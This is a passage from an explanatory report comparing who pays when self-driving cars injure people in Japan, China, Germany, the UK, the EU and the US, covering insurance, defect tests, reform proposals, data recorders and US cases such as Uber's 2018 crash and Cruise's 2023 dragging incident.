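Japanese lawyers often describe this as close to strict liability. Formally, it is a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, but the other two conditions make it much harder for the company to avoid liability. A company that had maintained its fleet perfectly would still have to pay the cyclist, because she had done nothing wrong. If she had been careless, the company would also have to prove that the driving system worked properly, even though it may know little about how the software works. In a product liability claim, the defendant does not have to prove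 there was no defect.

The Act covers only death and injury. The cyclist would need a separate claim under the civil code for the damage to the bicycle, and she would generally have to prove negligence.

She can claim directly from the compulsory insurer, but only up to 1.2 million yen for the injury itself and up to 40 million yen for permanent disability, depending on its severity. Even in the most serious category, this would leave 48.8 million of her 90 million yen in damages unpaid. The fleet company owes the rest, and voluntary insurance would usually cover it. The compulsory insurer makes no deduction for the victim's own carelessness unless she bears at least 70% of the fault, whereas a court would reduce the remaining damages in proportion to her fault.

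In 2018 a study group at the transport ministry considered whether automated driving required a different rule, such as making manufacturers share the cost of compulsory insurance or making them liable in place of the operator. The group recommended keeping the operator's liability for cars up to Level 4 and making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers afterwards. If a hacker took control of the taxi even though the company had kept its security up to date, the group thought the case should be treated like a car theft. The company would not count as the operator, and the government's compensation scheme, which also covers hit-and-run accidents, would pay the cyclist.

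Japan has allowed licensed Level 4 services since April 2023, but an insurer claiming against the manufacturer must still prove a defect or negligence. The cost therefore tends to stay with the operator's insurers, much as in Germany.

### China

In China, too, the cyclist would turn first to the compulsory insurer, but the policy covers at most 200,000 yuan. *Who Pays When Automated Driving Goes Wrong?* (Wang, 2026), an article for the business magazine *Caijing*, quotes the insurance scholar He Qihao, who puts the limits at 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. That leaves 3.8 million yuan of the cyclist's loss uncovered.

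For the remainder, the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the "motor vehicle side" liable if the cyclist was not at fault, and she does not have to show that anyone on that side was careless. If there is evidence that she was at fault, the court reduces the award accordingly. If the vehicle side was not at fault, it pays no more than 10%. If she had ridden through a red light and hit a taxi whose side was not at fault, she could expect somewhat less than 400,000 yuan from that side on top of the compulsory insurance. If she had caused the crash deliberately, she would get nothing.

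These rules work reasonably well when a driverless car injures a careful cyclist, but they leave two gaps. First, the law does not specify who counts as the motor vehicle side when nobody is driving. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation fills this gap locally by making the driver liable if there is one, and otherwise the owner or manager, who can then recover from the manufacturer if the car was defective. Second, if the cyclist was careless, a court has to decide whether the taxi was also at fault, and it is unclear what fault means for software. The court could ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash, or whether the company ran its fleet carelessly, and the answers may differ.

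In August 2026 China's legislature gave a first reading to a revision of the road safety law that adds a chapter on automated vehicles. The draft makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated driving function is active, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the company can avoid responsibility by proving that the violation was unrelated to the function, and that the public could comment on the draft until 26 September.

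The 2026 provision concerns traffic violations, for which the police impose penalties, though some reports treated it as a transfer of liability for accidents. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, presents the question as who should bear responsibility for "a traffic violation or crash". The law professor Zheng Fei told Wang that the provision does not transfer civil compensation, product liability or criminal responsibility to carmakers. The wording supports Zheng, because a 2021 proposal from the Ministry of Public Security would have divided responsibility between driver and developer for both violations and accidents, whereas the 2026 provision leaves accidents out. Elsewhere, the draft keeps the existing rules on compensation and extends compulsory insurance to automated vehicles, with details to follow from the government.

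If the taxi had failed to give way, its manufacturer would therefore face the penalty, while the cyclist's bill would go to the insurers and the fleet company. An official finding that the taxi broke a traffic rule might still help her as evidence if the company tried to blame her, and it might help an insurer that later sued the manufacturer.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance for lower courts, the *Opinions on the Lawful Trial of Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *Opinions* generally apply fault liability to harm involving AI unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or a presumption of fault. In judging fault, courts should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious the risks were. They should also consider what developers and providers did, or could technically have done, to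 prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control that harm.

If no statute specifically covers the AI that caused the harm, the victim generally has to prove fault. The cyclist keeps her protection despite this rule, because the Opinions leave accidents involving automated vehicles under the civil code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. Under the Opinions, a victim can also claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash, and courts can order whoever holds the driving data to produce it. The court deliberately left open questions on which there is no consensus yet, according to *People-Centred and Intelligent for Good* (2026), an article in its newspaper.

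The small compulsory policy may be a bigger problem for the cyclist than any of this. He Qihao argues that its limits do not match the risks of automated cars, and that deciding who is at fault before paying could delay compensation when several companies and an algorithm are involved. The policy also excludes people inside the car, although the person in the driver's seat becomes more like a passenger once the system takes over. The draft encourages but does not require manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy additional commercial insurance.

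### When the system hands back control

Unlike the taxi, a Level 3 car depends on a person to take over when it asks. Suppose a private owner is watching a film while the car drives. The system reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle and asks the owner to take over. Five seconds later, as the owner reaches for the wheel, the car hits the cyclist. The owner may have been too slow, the request may have come too late, or both.

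German law lets the owner watch the film but requires them to take over without delay when the system prompts them. They must also take over without a prompt if they notice, or should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. The system must give them enough time to take over. The Road Traffic Act does not specify a number of seconds for either duty, so a court would have to decide whether five seconds was long enough for this driver on this road. If the owner is the driver, they are presumed to be at fault under section 18. To rebut that presumption, they would probably rely on the car's stored record of when the system was active and when it prompted them to take over.

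None of this delays the cyclist's claim. The owner is also the keeper, who is liable whether the human or the machine made the mistake. The dispute about the five seconds affects only whether the insurer can get money back from the manufacturer. The result is similar in Japan, where the operator would have to prove that the driver had been careful and that the system had worked properly to avoid liability.

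In Britain, what the cyclist has to prove can depend on when the owner took over the driving. If the system was still driving, the insurer is directly liable. She must prove the owner's negligence, as in an ordinary accident, if the owner had taken over and then steered badly. The 2018 Act also covers accidents that the automated vehicle only partly caused, so if the car was heading for her before the owner touched the wheel, she can probably rely on the Act even though the owner could have avoided her. One insurer will normally cover both kinds of driving, so she should know where to send the claim in either case.

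The owner is in a weaker position than other victims. Johnson (2023), in *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, explains that a person in charge who negligently lets the car start driving itself in unsuitable conditions cannot claim for their own injuries if that negligence wholly caused the accident. If it was only part of the cause, the insurer can reduce the payment. Other victims still receive compensation. Under the 2024 Act, the user-in-charge keeps their immunity from driving offences for a set period after the car signals them to take over. When that period ends, they have a driver's responsibilities, even if they have not responded to the signal.

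China has the least settled rules. The draft law distinguishes only between an active and an inactive system, and Zheng Fei notes that it does not specify whether taking over is a right or a duty, or who is liable during the handover. Cui Dongshu, of a car industry association, suggested to Wang that responsibility should depend on how quickly the driver responded. Courts could measure that, but a quick response proves little if the request to take over came too late for anyone to act on it. A careful cyclist can claim from the vehicle side in any case. Liability during the handover may matter a great deal to the owner, because the compulsory policy pays so little and the manufacturer is liable only for a defect.

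The same problem already exists with driver assistance. *"Dumping the Blame at the Last Moment" Is History* (Liu, 2026) describes crashes in which the assistance system switched itself off about a second before impact, leaving the human formally in control. In a criminal case that it published as guidance in February 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that drivers remain responsible while using driver assistance, even if they leave the driver's seat (Caixin, *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026). Under the September Opinions, a victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car and the driver's fault together caused the harm.

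Under the Opinions, a system that switches off just before a crash is not automatically defective, since the driver was supposed to be watching the road. The victim still has to show that something was wrong with the system, such as a failure to warn the driver in time. Liu's headline overstates the change by suggesting that switching off at the last second will no longer protect carmakers.

The table returns to the original crash, in which the Level 4 taxi was driving itself.

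| | Who pays first | What the cyclist must prove | Defences and limits | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper's insurer, for the full €500,000 | Injury from the operation of the car, and the loss | Force majeure; her own carelessness; €10 million ceiling for injuries | The insurer, unless it can prove a claim against the manufacturer |
| United Kingdom | The car's insurer, for the full £430,000 | That a listed car was driving itself and caused the injury, and the loss | Her own carelessness; no ceiling for injuries; tampering and missed updates do not affect her claim | The insurer, unless it can prove a claim against someone else; a fleet company that tampered or missed an update may have to repay it |
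| Japan | The compulsory insurer, for at most 41.2 million of 90 million yen; then the operator or its voluntary insurer | Injury from the operation of the car, and the loss; negligence for the bicycle | The operator must prove due care, someone else's fault and a car without defects; her own carelessness | The operator and its insurers, unless they can prove a claim against the manufacturer |
| China | The compulsory insurer, for at most 200,000 of 4 million yuan; then the vehicle side or its commercial insurer | That the car injured her, and the loss | Her own fault; a 10% limit if the vehicle side was not at fault; nothing for a deliberate collision | The vehicle side and its insurers, unless they can prove a defect |

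## When is the maker of a driving system liable for a defect?

An insurer that has paid the victim of a self-driving car crash usually has to prove negligence or a defect to recover the money from the manufacturer. A defect may be little easier to prove than negligence, even though the manufacturer cannot defend itself against a defect claim by showing that it was careful. Most disputes about driving software concern its design, and courts often judge a design by weighing the same risks and benefits as in a negligence case.

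Suppose a Level 4 car approaches a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in low sun. The software misclassifies her as a road sign, and the car hits her without braking. This error occurs once in 40 million miles and never appeared in the manufacturer's careful testing. If 20,000 of these cars each drive 20,000 miles a year, the error injures about ten people a year. Assume each injury costs $1 million.

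### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American courts generally distinguish manufacturing, design and warning defects, as does the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), an influential summary of product liability law.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design. If the factory had fitted this car's camera at the wrong angle and the software had missed the woman as a result, the manufacturer would have to pay, however carefully it had inspected its cars. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) give the example of an alert that fails to sound when the driver needs to take over.

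The woman's accident does not fit this category well, because every car in the fleet runs an identical copy of the software and her car's copy worked as built. She could argue that the manufacturer intended its cars to recognise pedestrians, so any failure to do so departs from the design. But almost every bad design fails to do what its designer intended, so accepting that argument would leave hardly any defects classified as design defects.

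A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. If the manufacturer knew that the software made errors in low sun, it should have warned the fleet company, which could have kept its cars off the road at dusk. Warnings matter more at Level 3, where a person has to know when to take over. Abraham and Rabin expect this kind of claim to disappear once cars no longer rely on a driver.

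The remaining possibility is a design defect, a danger present in every car built as the manufacturer planned. American states use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

### Consumer expectations and risk-utility

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The woman would argue that everyone expects a car not to drive into a person in plain view. The manufacturer would answer that ordinary people don't know how often to expect such software to make mistakes. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the design. Abraham and Rabin therefore think claims about automated driving are less likely to succeed under this test. They add that once software causes nearly all injuries, the product's complexity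 will no longer be a rational ground for refusing compensation.

Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the danger of a design with the cost of reducing it. The Restatement requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced or avoided the harm. The woman might propose a thermal camera, which would prevent nine of the ten accidents each year, or software that brakes more often when a detection is uncertain, which would prevent eight. The software change would also cause 500 extra rear-end collisions a year, costing $20,000 each.

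| Alternative design | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Is the existing design defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera at $300 per car per year | $6 million | $9 million | Probably |
| Thermal camera at $600 per car per year | $12 million | $9 million | Probably not |
| Software that brakes more readily | $10 million | $8 million | Probably not |

A court could make the same calculation in a negligence case. The product liability claim still helps the woman, because she does not have to show who at the company should have thought of the camera. But she loses either claim if no affordable alternative existed.

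She would also need expert witnesses to show that the alternative would have worked. Driving software often relies on machine learning, so there may be no faulty line of code to point to. Engineers could retrain the system on pictures taken in low sun, but this might make it worse at something else. Abraham and Rabin expect reasonable alternatives to become harder to identify as manufacturers continually revise their software and protect it as a trade secret. If the manufacturer retrained the system after the accident, American federal courts would generally not let the woman use that change to prove the earlier version was defective.

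A paper on driverless cars from Brookings, an American think tank, argues, however, that existing tort and contract law can deal with nearly all of these questions and that broad new liability statutes are unnecessary. Courts have applied the risk-utility test to complicated machines before. But even if the law is clear, the experts could cost more than a minor injury claim is worth.

### What should the system be compared with?

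Suppose that, in similar conditions, human drivers hit a pedestrian once every 10 million miles on average, the best rival system does so once every 100 million, and the car that hit the woman does so once every 40 million. That car is four times as safe as the average human driver but less than half as safe as the best rival system.

The average human driver is the easiest standard to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Marchant and Lindor (2012) identify how much weight courts give to the overall comparison with human drivers as a key factor in manufacturers' liability. A manufacturer can argue that its cars prevent three accidents for each one they cause, but the injured woman can answer that she still has hospital bills to pay.

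Comparing a driving system with its best rival gives manufacturers the strongest reason to improve, but it could make every other car on the market defective whenever one company made a breakthrough. The rival may also have achieved its safety record by driving more slowly or by not operating at dusk, so a court would have to compare the systems under the same conditions.

A third possible standard is how a careful human would have driven, and a court can apply it to a single crash. The court would ask whether an attentive driver would have seen the woman in time, regardless of the system's record over millions of miles.

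### Geistfeld's safety tests

The law professor Mark Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes judging a car's design mainly by its aggregate safety. A manufacturer would not be liable for a design defect if testing before sale showed that the car was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles and the manufacturer warned consumers about the remaining risks. The car in the example would pass. The manufacturer could still be liable for breaking federal safety regulations, or for failing to give bystanders' safety the same weight as its customers'. This approach is attractive because manufacturers would know the standard in advance and courts would not have to re-examine the software after every crash.

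Abraham and Rabin object that the standard is too low. If automation reduces accidents by 80 to 90%, as some forecasts suggest, automated cars will be five to ten times as safe as conventional ones and will easily meet it, even if their makers leave out cheap improvements. Product liability law has never excused a design because it was better than an obsolete one. They point out that a chainsaw's trigger guard can be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one without a guard. Geistfeld accepts that the comparison with conventional cars suits only a transitional period.

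An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, which is one reason Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, advise against relying on it alone. Suppose human drivers kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians, while automated cars covering the same distance kill 5 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by half, but walking becomes more dangerous. Geistfeld's duty towards bystanders might address this case, but the required warnings would not, because pedestrians never receive them.

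Testing would also be demanding. In the example, a system twice as safe as the average human would hit a pedestrian in these conditions once in 20 million miles. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 60 million test miles without such an accident. A test of all accidents combined would need fewer miles but could miss a weakness that affects only people pushing bicycles.

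### The computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a statute that would treat the driving system as a "computer driver" with a duty of care. The computer driver would be negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay damages. The woman would have to show only that such a person would have seen her and braked. A video of the crash might be enough, and she would not need an expert on machine learning.

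Their test resembles Abbott's, but the manufacturer could not avoid ordinary claims by showing that its cars were safer on average. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) would keep product liability for its more usual role and use negligence for everyday crashes. The proposal also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers and accident claims. Widen and Koopman do not want responsibility for liability rules to move to the federal government just because equipment has replaced the driver.

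*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, proposes liability rules for cars that share the driving with a person. The rules distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, and specify who is responsible in each mode and when responsibility passes from the machine to the human. Under these rules, the human could not be contributorily negligent during part of a handover, so that a manufacturer could not blame a driver who had only a moment to react.

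The proposal's weakness is that machines and people have different abilities. If the woman had been crossing an unlit road at night, an attentive human might have missed her. In that case the manufacturer would owe nothing under the computer-driver rule, even if a cheap sensor would have detected her. She could still bring a product liability claim, but she would have to prove a reasonable alternative design.

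### Dropping the defect test

Other scholars would make manufacturers pay without proof of either a defect or bad driving. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) proposes "common enterprise liability". As Abraham and Rabin describe it, car manufacturers and component makers would be strictly liable for all injuries related to highly automated cars. Their liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them. The woman would not have to find out whether the camera, the software or the way they worked together was to blame.

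Abraham and Rabin think there is no need to involve the component makers. The car manufacturer can estimate in advance how often each part will cause an accident and negotiate a lower price or a promise of repayment from the supplier. Joint liability could also make a small camera company pay for a crash in which its camera worked perfectly, at least until it recovered the money from the others.

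Under their own scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), car manufacturers would bear the cost by paying into a fund that compensates people for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a Level 4 or 5 car. The scheme is modeled on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault and employees give up most of their right to sue.

The fund would pay all the woman's medical expenses, up to $1 million for lost wages and up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries. If she died, her heirs would receive up to $1 million. She could not sue the manufacturer for an ordinary defect, but state law could still allow a claim for punitive damages if the manufacturer's conduct was especially bad. The fund would not pay for the bicycle, because Abraham and Rabin expect people to insure their own property. It would also exclude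 injuries caused by the owner's negligence or changes to the car.

Under the risk-utility test, a manufacturer owes nothing for an accident that no available design could have prevented. Under MER it would pay for that accident, so it would have a reason to research designs that could prevent similar ones. The price of each car would also reflect the cost of its accidents.

Manufacturers would still pay for some injuries after taking every worthwhile precaution, and the resulting higher prices could keep people in more dangerous conventional cars, as Abbott fears. Abraham and Rabin expect this effect to be minimal because automated cars will be so profitable and because payments to a fund are easier to predict than verdicts. But they were forecasting for an industry that barely existed when they wrote. The scheme may also weaken manufacturers' incentives to prevent collisions between two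 automated cars. Each manufacturer would pay for injuries to its own cars' passengers and so, as in Shavell's model, would consider only part of the total harm.

MER would still leave some disputes about what caused a crash. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car would receive nothing, because the injury would not have arisen out of the car's operation. The fund would have to decide whether the woman had done this.

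Abraham and Rabin would also wait to introduce the scheme, by federal law, until about a quarter of registered vehicles were at Level 4 or 5. They thought it might take decades for such cars to dominate the roads. Until the scheme began, victims would rely on ordinary negligence and product liability. The law professor Kyle Logue, in the Cato Institute article, would avoid the wait by making manufacturers liable for crashes involving any car, including those that people drive. But manufacturers would then pay for the mistakes of human drivers, over whom they have much less control.

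Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that whether it makes sense to drop the defect test for a product depends on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Driverless cars seem good candidates for this because the manufacturer controls the software and most crashes happen independently of each other, which makes them insurable. A fault that every car acquired in the same update would be harder to insure.

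### What Europe's new directive covers

European Union law keeps the defect test but makes it easier to satisfy. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) defines a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, along with the product's design, foreseeable use, cybersecurity and ability to keep learning.

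Under the Directive, a car is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the woman could not win on the rival's record alone. She could still use it as evidence of what the public may expect. The recitals, which explain the binding articles, state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which is hard to reconcile with the second half of Geistfeld's proposal. They also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. But the Directive does not specify whether driving software must match an average driver, a careful one or something better.

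Software now counts as a product whether it runs in the car, comes from the cloud or is part of a subscription. A company that supplied the recognition software would therefore also be a manufacturer. If its defective software made the car defective, the woman could claim the full amount from either the supplier or the carmaker. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a carmaker that builds such software into a car is liable for its defects.

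The woman could recover for physical injury and for medically recognised psychological harm. She could also claim for the bicycle, unless she used it only for work, and for private photographs lost with her phone. The European Parliament and Council excluded damage to the defective product itself, so the fleet company could not claim for the car under these rules. Pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own either. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. National law cannot cap the total a manufacturer has to pay.

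A motor insurer that has compensated the woman can take over her claim, including the help with evidence described below. This could make it easier for German insurers to recover money from manufacturers. National law still governs claims based on fault, since the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Evidence and presumptions

The burden of proof stays with the claimant. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated data in an understandable form, and can restrict who sees its trade secrets.

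A court must presume that the car was defective if any of the following is true:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce;
- the car breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The woman would probably argue that driving into a visible pedestrian is an obvious malfunction. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which nobody would dispute is defective. A manufacturer would certainly dispute that its driving system was defective, and might point out that the system drives 40 million miles between mistakes. European courts have not yet decided when a software malfunction counts as "obvious".

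If a case is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even after disclosure, she only has to show that they are likely. The court must then presume them. This is a lower standard of proof than usual, since many countries normally require a high degree of probability. She does not have to explain how the AI works or prove why it is hard to explain. If she has proved the defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

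The manufacturer may rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the woman was hidden behind a van until the last moment and that no car could have stopped. But if it cannot explain the crash, it is likely to lose a case it might have won under the ordinary burden of proof.

### Updates and the state of the art

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The European Parliament and Council removed this defence for defects in software, updates and related digital services within the manufacturer's control. They also removed it for cars that become unsafe because they lack a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control of the car for this purpose. If an update in 2028 caused the software to mistake the woman for a sign, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that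 the car was safe in 2027.

The Directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply one. If the manufacturer offered the update and the owner did not install it, the missing update is outside the manufacturer's control, but the version originally sold may still have been defective. Either way, the woman could hold the keeper liable.

Time limits weaken this protection for older cars. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the car first reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does. A pedestrian injured in 2038 by a car that reached the market in 2027 could not bring this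 kind of claim, even if the manufacturer was still updating the car, unless an update had substantially modified it.

The state-of-the-art defence protects a manufacturer only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. In the woman's case, the manufacturer would have to show that no available method could have revealed that the system confused pedestrians with signs. This would be difficult if the fleet's data already contained near misses. Knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the car also counts, so the defence should become weaker as evidence accumulates and the company can still send a correction.

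Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence. They may also introduce new ones for particular types of product if these are proportionate and in the public interest. A country could therefore hold the makers of driving software liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

The new rules apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to those marketed earlier. The German text originally covered only products marketed after 9 December, but the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it to include the 9th. A later software update that substantially modified an older car could arguably bring it under the new rules, which treat a substantially modified product as new.

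Germany has reformed its product liability law in time. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), described the reform as the first comprehensive one since 1989. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the Bundestag had passed the law. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), the law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December.

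Austria is late in implementing the Directive. The government consulted on a draft until 12 November but, according to Januschewsky, had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so until Austria passes its law, an injured pedestrian there would have to rely on the existing statute, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

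### Driving-data recorders

A right to evidence is useful only if the car has recorded something. The United Nations forum that develops vehicle regulations has worked on a recorder for Levels 3 to 5. It records interactions between the driver and the system around a critical safety event, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. In the five-second handover discussed earlier, this record could show when the system asked the owner to take over and when the owner responded. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that the forum endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025 and was discussing how to include them in its planned regulations on automated driving.

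China's national standard *GB 44497-2024*, in force since January 2026, makes data recorders compulsory and covers data on the car's movement, the state of the driving system, the surroundings and the driver's actions. A draft described in *China: New regulations for vehicle cyber security and data storage systems* (2023) required recorders in cars at Level 3 and above and set criteria for triggering a recording. From 1 January 2027, a separate standard will require data recording for driver assistance, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). These records should help in cases where an assistance system switched itself off just before a crash.

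A recorder shows what the car did more clearly than why it did it. In the woman's case, the recording could show that the system was driving and did not brake. To prove that the software misclassified her as a sign, she might also need the raw camera images, the internal classifications and the exact software version. The manufacturer is more likely than the keeper to have these, or at least the tools to interpret them.

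Controlling a car's data recorder does not guarantee access to the important evidence. In Germany, section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires cars with a Level 3 system to store the time and position of handovers, takeover requests and technical faults. After an accident, the keeper must arrange for anyone who needs this data for a claim to receive it. But the data show little more than whether the human or the system was driving. In China, courts can order disclosure of driving data, and this power could extend to the manufacturer.

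In the European Union, a court should presume that a car was defective if the law required it to log its operation and the manufacturer did not equip it to do so. The presumption does not apply if the recorder worked but captured too little, so how much the rule helps victims depends on how much data legislators require cars to record.

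## What have United States courts and insurance claims shown so far?

In the United States, a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi usually has to prove negligence or a defect to recover her full loss. State law governs most accident claims, and unlike Germany, states generally do not make a car's keeper strictly liable. New York and Florida come closer than most because they make a car's owner pay for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission, but the victim must still show that the driver was negligent. About a dozen states also require no-fault insurance, which covers limited medical costs and lost earnings regardless of who caused the crash.

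Courts have rarely had to apply these rules to driverless cars, because the companies have settled the best-known claims. The most important verdict so far involved a driver-assistance system.

### Who counts as the operator?

Many state legislatures have decided who "operates" a car that nobody is driving. Florida's statute names the automated driving system. Michigan also treats the system as the driver, but only when deciding whether it obeyed traffic laws. A 2017 Texas law named the system's owner for the same limited purpose. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage.

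As with Arizona's rule for delivery robots, these definitions mainly determine who is responsible for traffic violations. Florida's definition does not help a victim decide whom to sue, because it treats a program as the operator and a program has no money. Reyes Law, a Texas firm that represents crash victims, notes that a claimant must still prove negligence or a defect even if the robotaxi company counts as the operator. California's definition may show who owed the cyclist a duty of care, but she still has to prove that the company breached it. DK Law, another firm that represents victims, therefore goes too far when it writes that the definition makes Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, legally responsible "from the moment of impact".

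Michigan goes further for some manufacturer-run fleets, requiring the manufacturer to assume liability for every incident in which the automated driving system is at fault. Victims therefore don't have to work out whom to sue, but, as in China, the law leaves open what fault means for software.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Sweat's *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* describes the notice as official evidence of fault. It could help a claimant, since breaking a safety law often creates a presumption of negligence in California. But the manufacturer can dispute the violation, and the notice does not show that the violation caused an injury.

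Insurance requirements vary widely between states. California requires $5 million of cover or an equivalent guarantee, and Florida requires $1 million for driverless taxi networks. The 2017 Texas law required only the ordinary motor minimum of $30,000 for one injured person. If a cyclist lost $500,000, the compulsory cover would pay all of it in California and Florida but only 6% in Texas, where she would depend on the company's own money or additional insurance for the rest. Other states are still deciding, and *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (Cline, 2026) describes a Virginia working group that is considering rules on permits, insurance and liability.

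The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, but the governing statute allows state common-law claims even against companies that comply with them. Such a claim may still fail if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal standard. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints.

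The same argument could arise over driving software. NHTSA is planning tests of how automated vehicles behave on the road and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A manufacturer whose car had passed the tests might argue that a jury could not hold it to a higher standard. Congress could settle the matter either way. The SELF DRIVE Act, which passed the House in 2017 but never passed the Senate, would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of automated cars while expressly preserving common-law claims.

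### Cars that drove themselves

In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt was testing General Motors' driving system in San Francisco with a backup driver on board. It began to change lanes, then moved back and collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, he claimed only negligence, arguing that the car itself had driven carelessly, so he did not need to identify a software defect. General Motors accepted that the car had to be driven with reasonable care but denied any carelessness and blamed Nilsson for the collision. The parties settled in 2018 for an undisclosed sum, so no court ruled on whether existing law already allowed Nilsson's theory, which was close to Widen and Koopman's later proposal for a "computer driver".

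One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum.

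The software failed, but the family might have won without proving a defect, because Uber would ordinarily be vicariously liable if its employee had negligently failed to watch the road. Uber could have argued that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and a jury might then have reduced the damages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so criminal responsibility can fall on an individual even when the company pays the compensation.

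In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi with no one inside, run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Press reports in 2024 put Cruise's settlement with her at between $8 million and $12 million.

The human driver fled, so a court might have had to decide how much of the woman's injury came from the first impact and how much from the robotaxi. The dragging would probably have been the easiest part of the case to prove, because a careful human who had just hit someone would not pull over without first checking where that person was. Cruise also paid penalties for withholding information about the dragging from regulators, but these did not compensate the victim.

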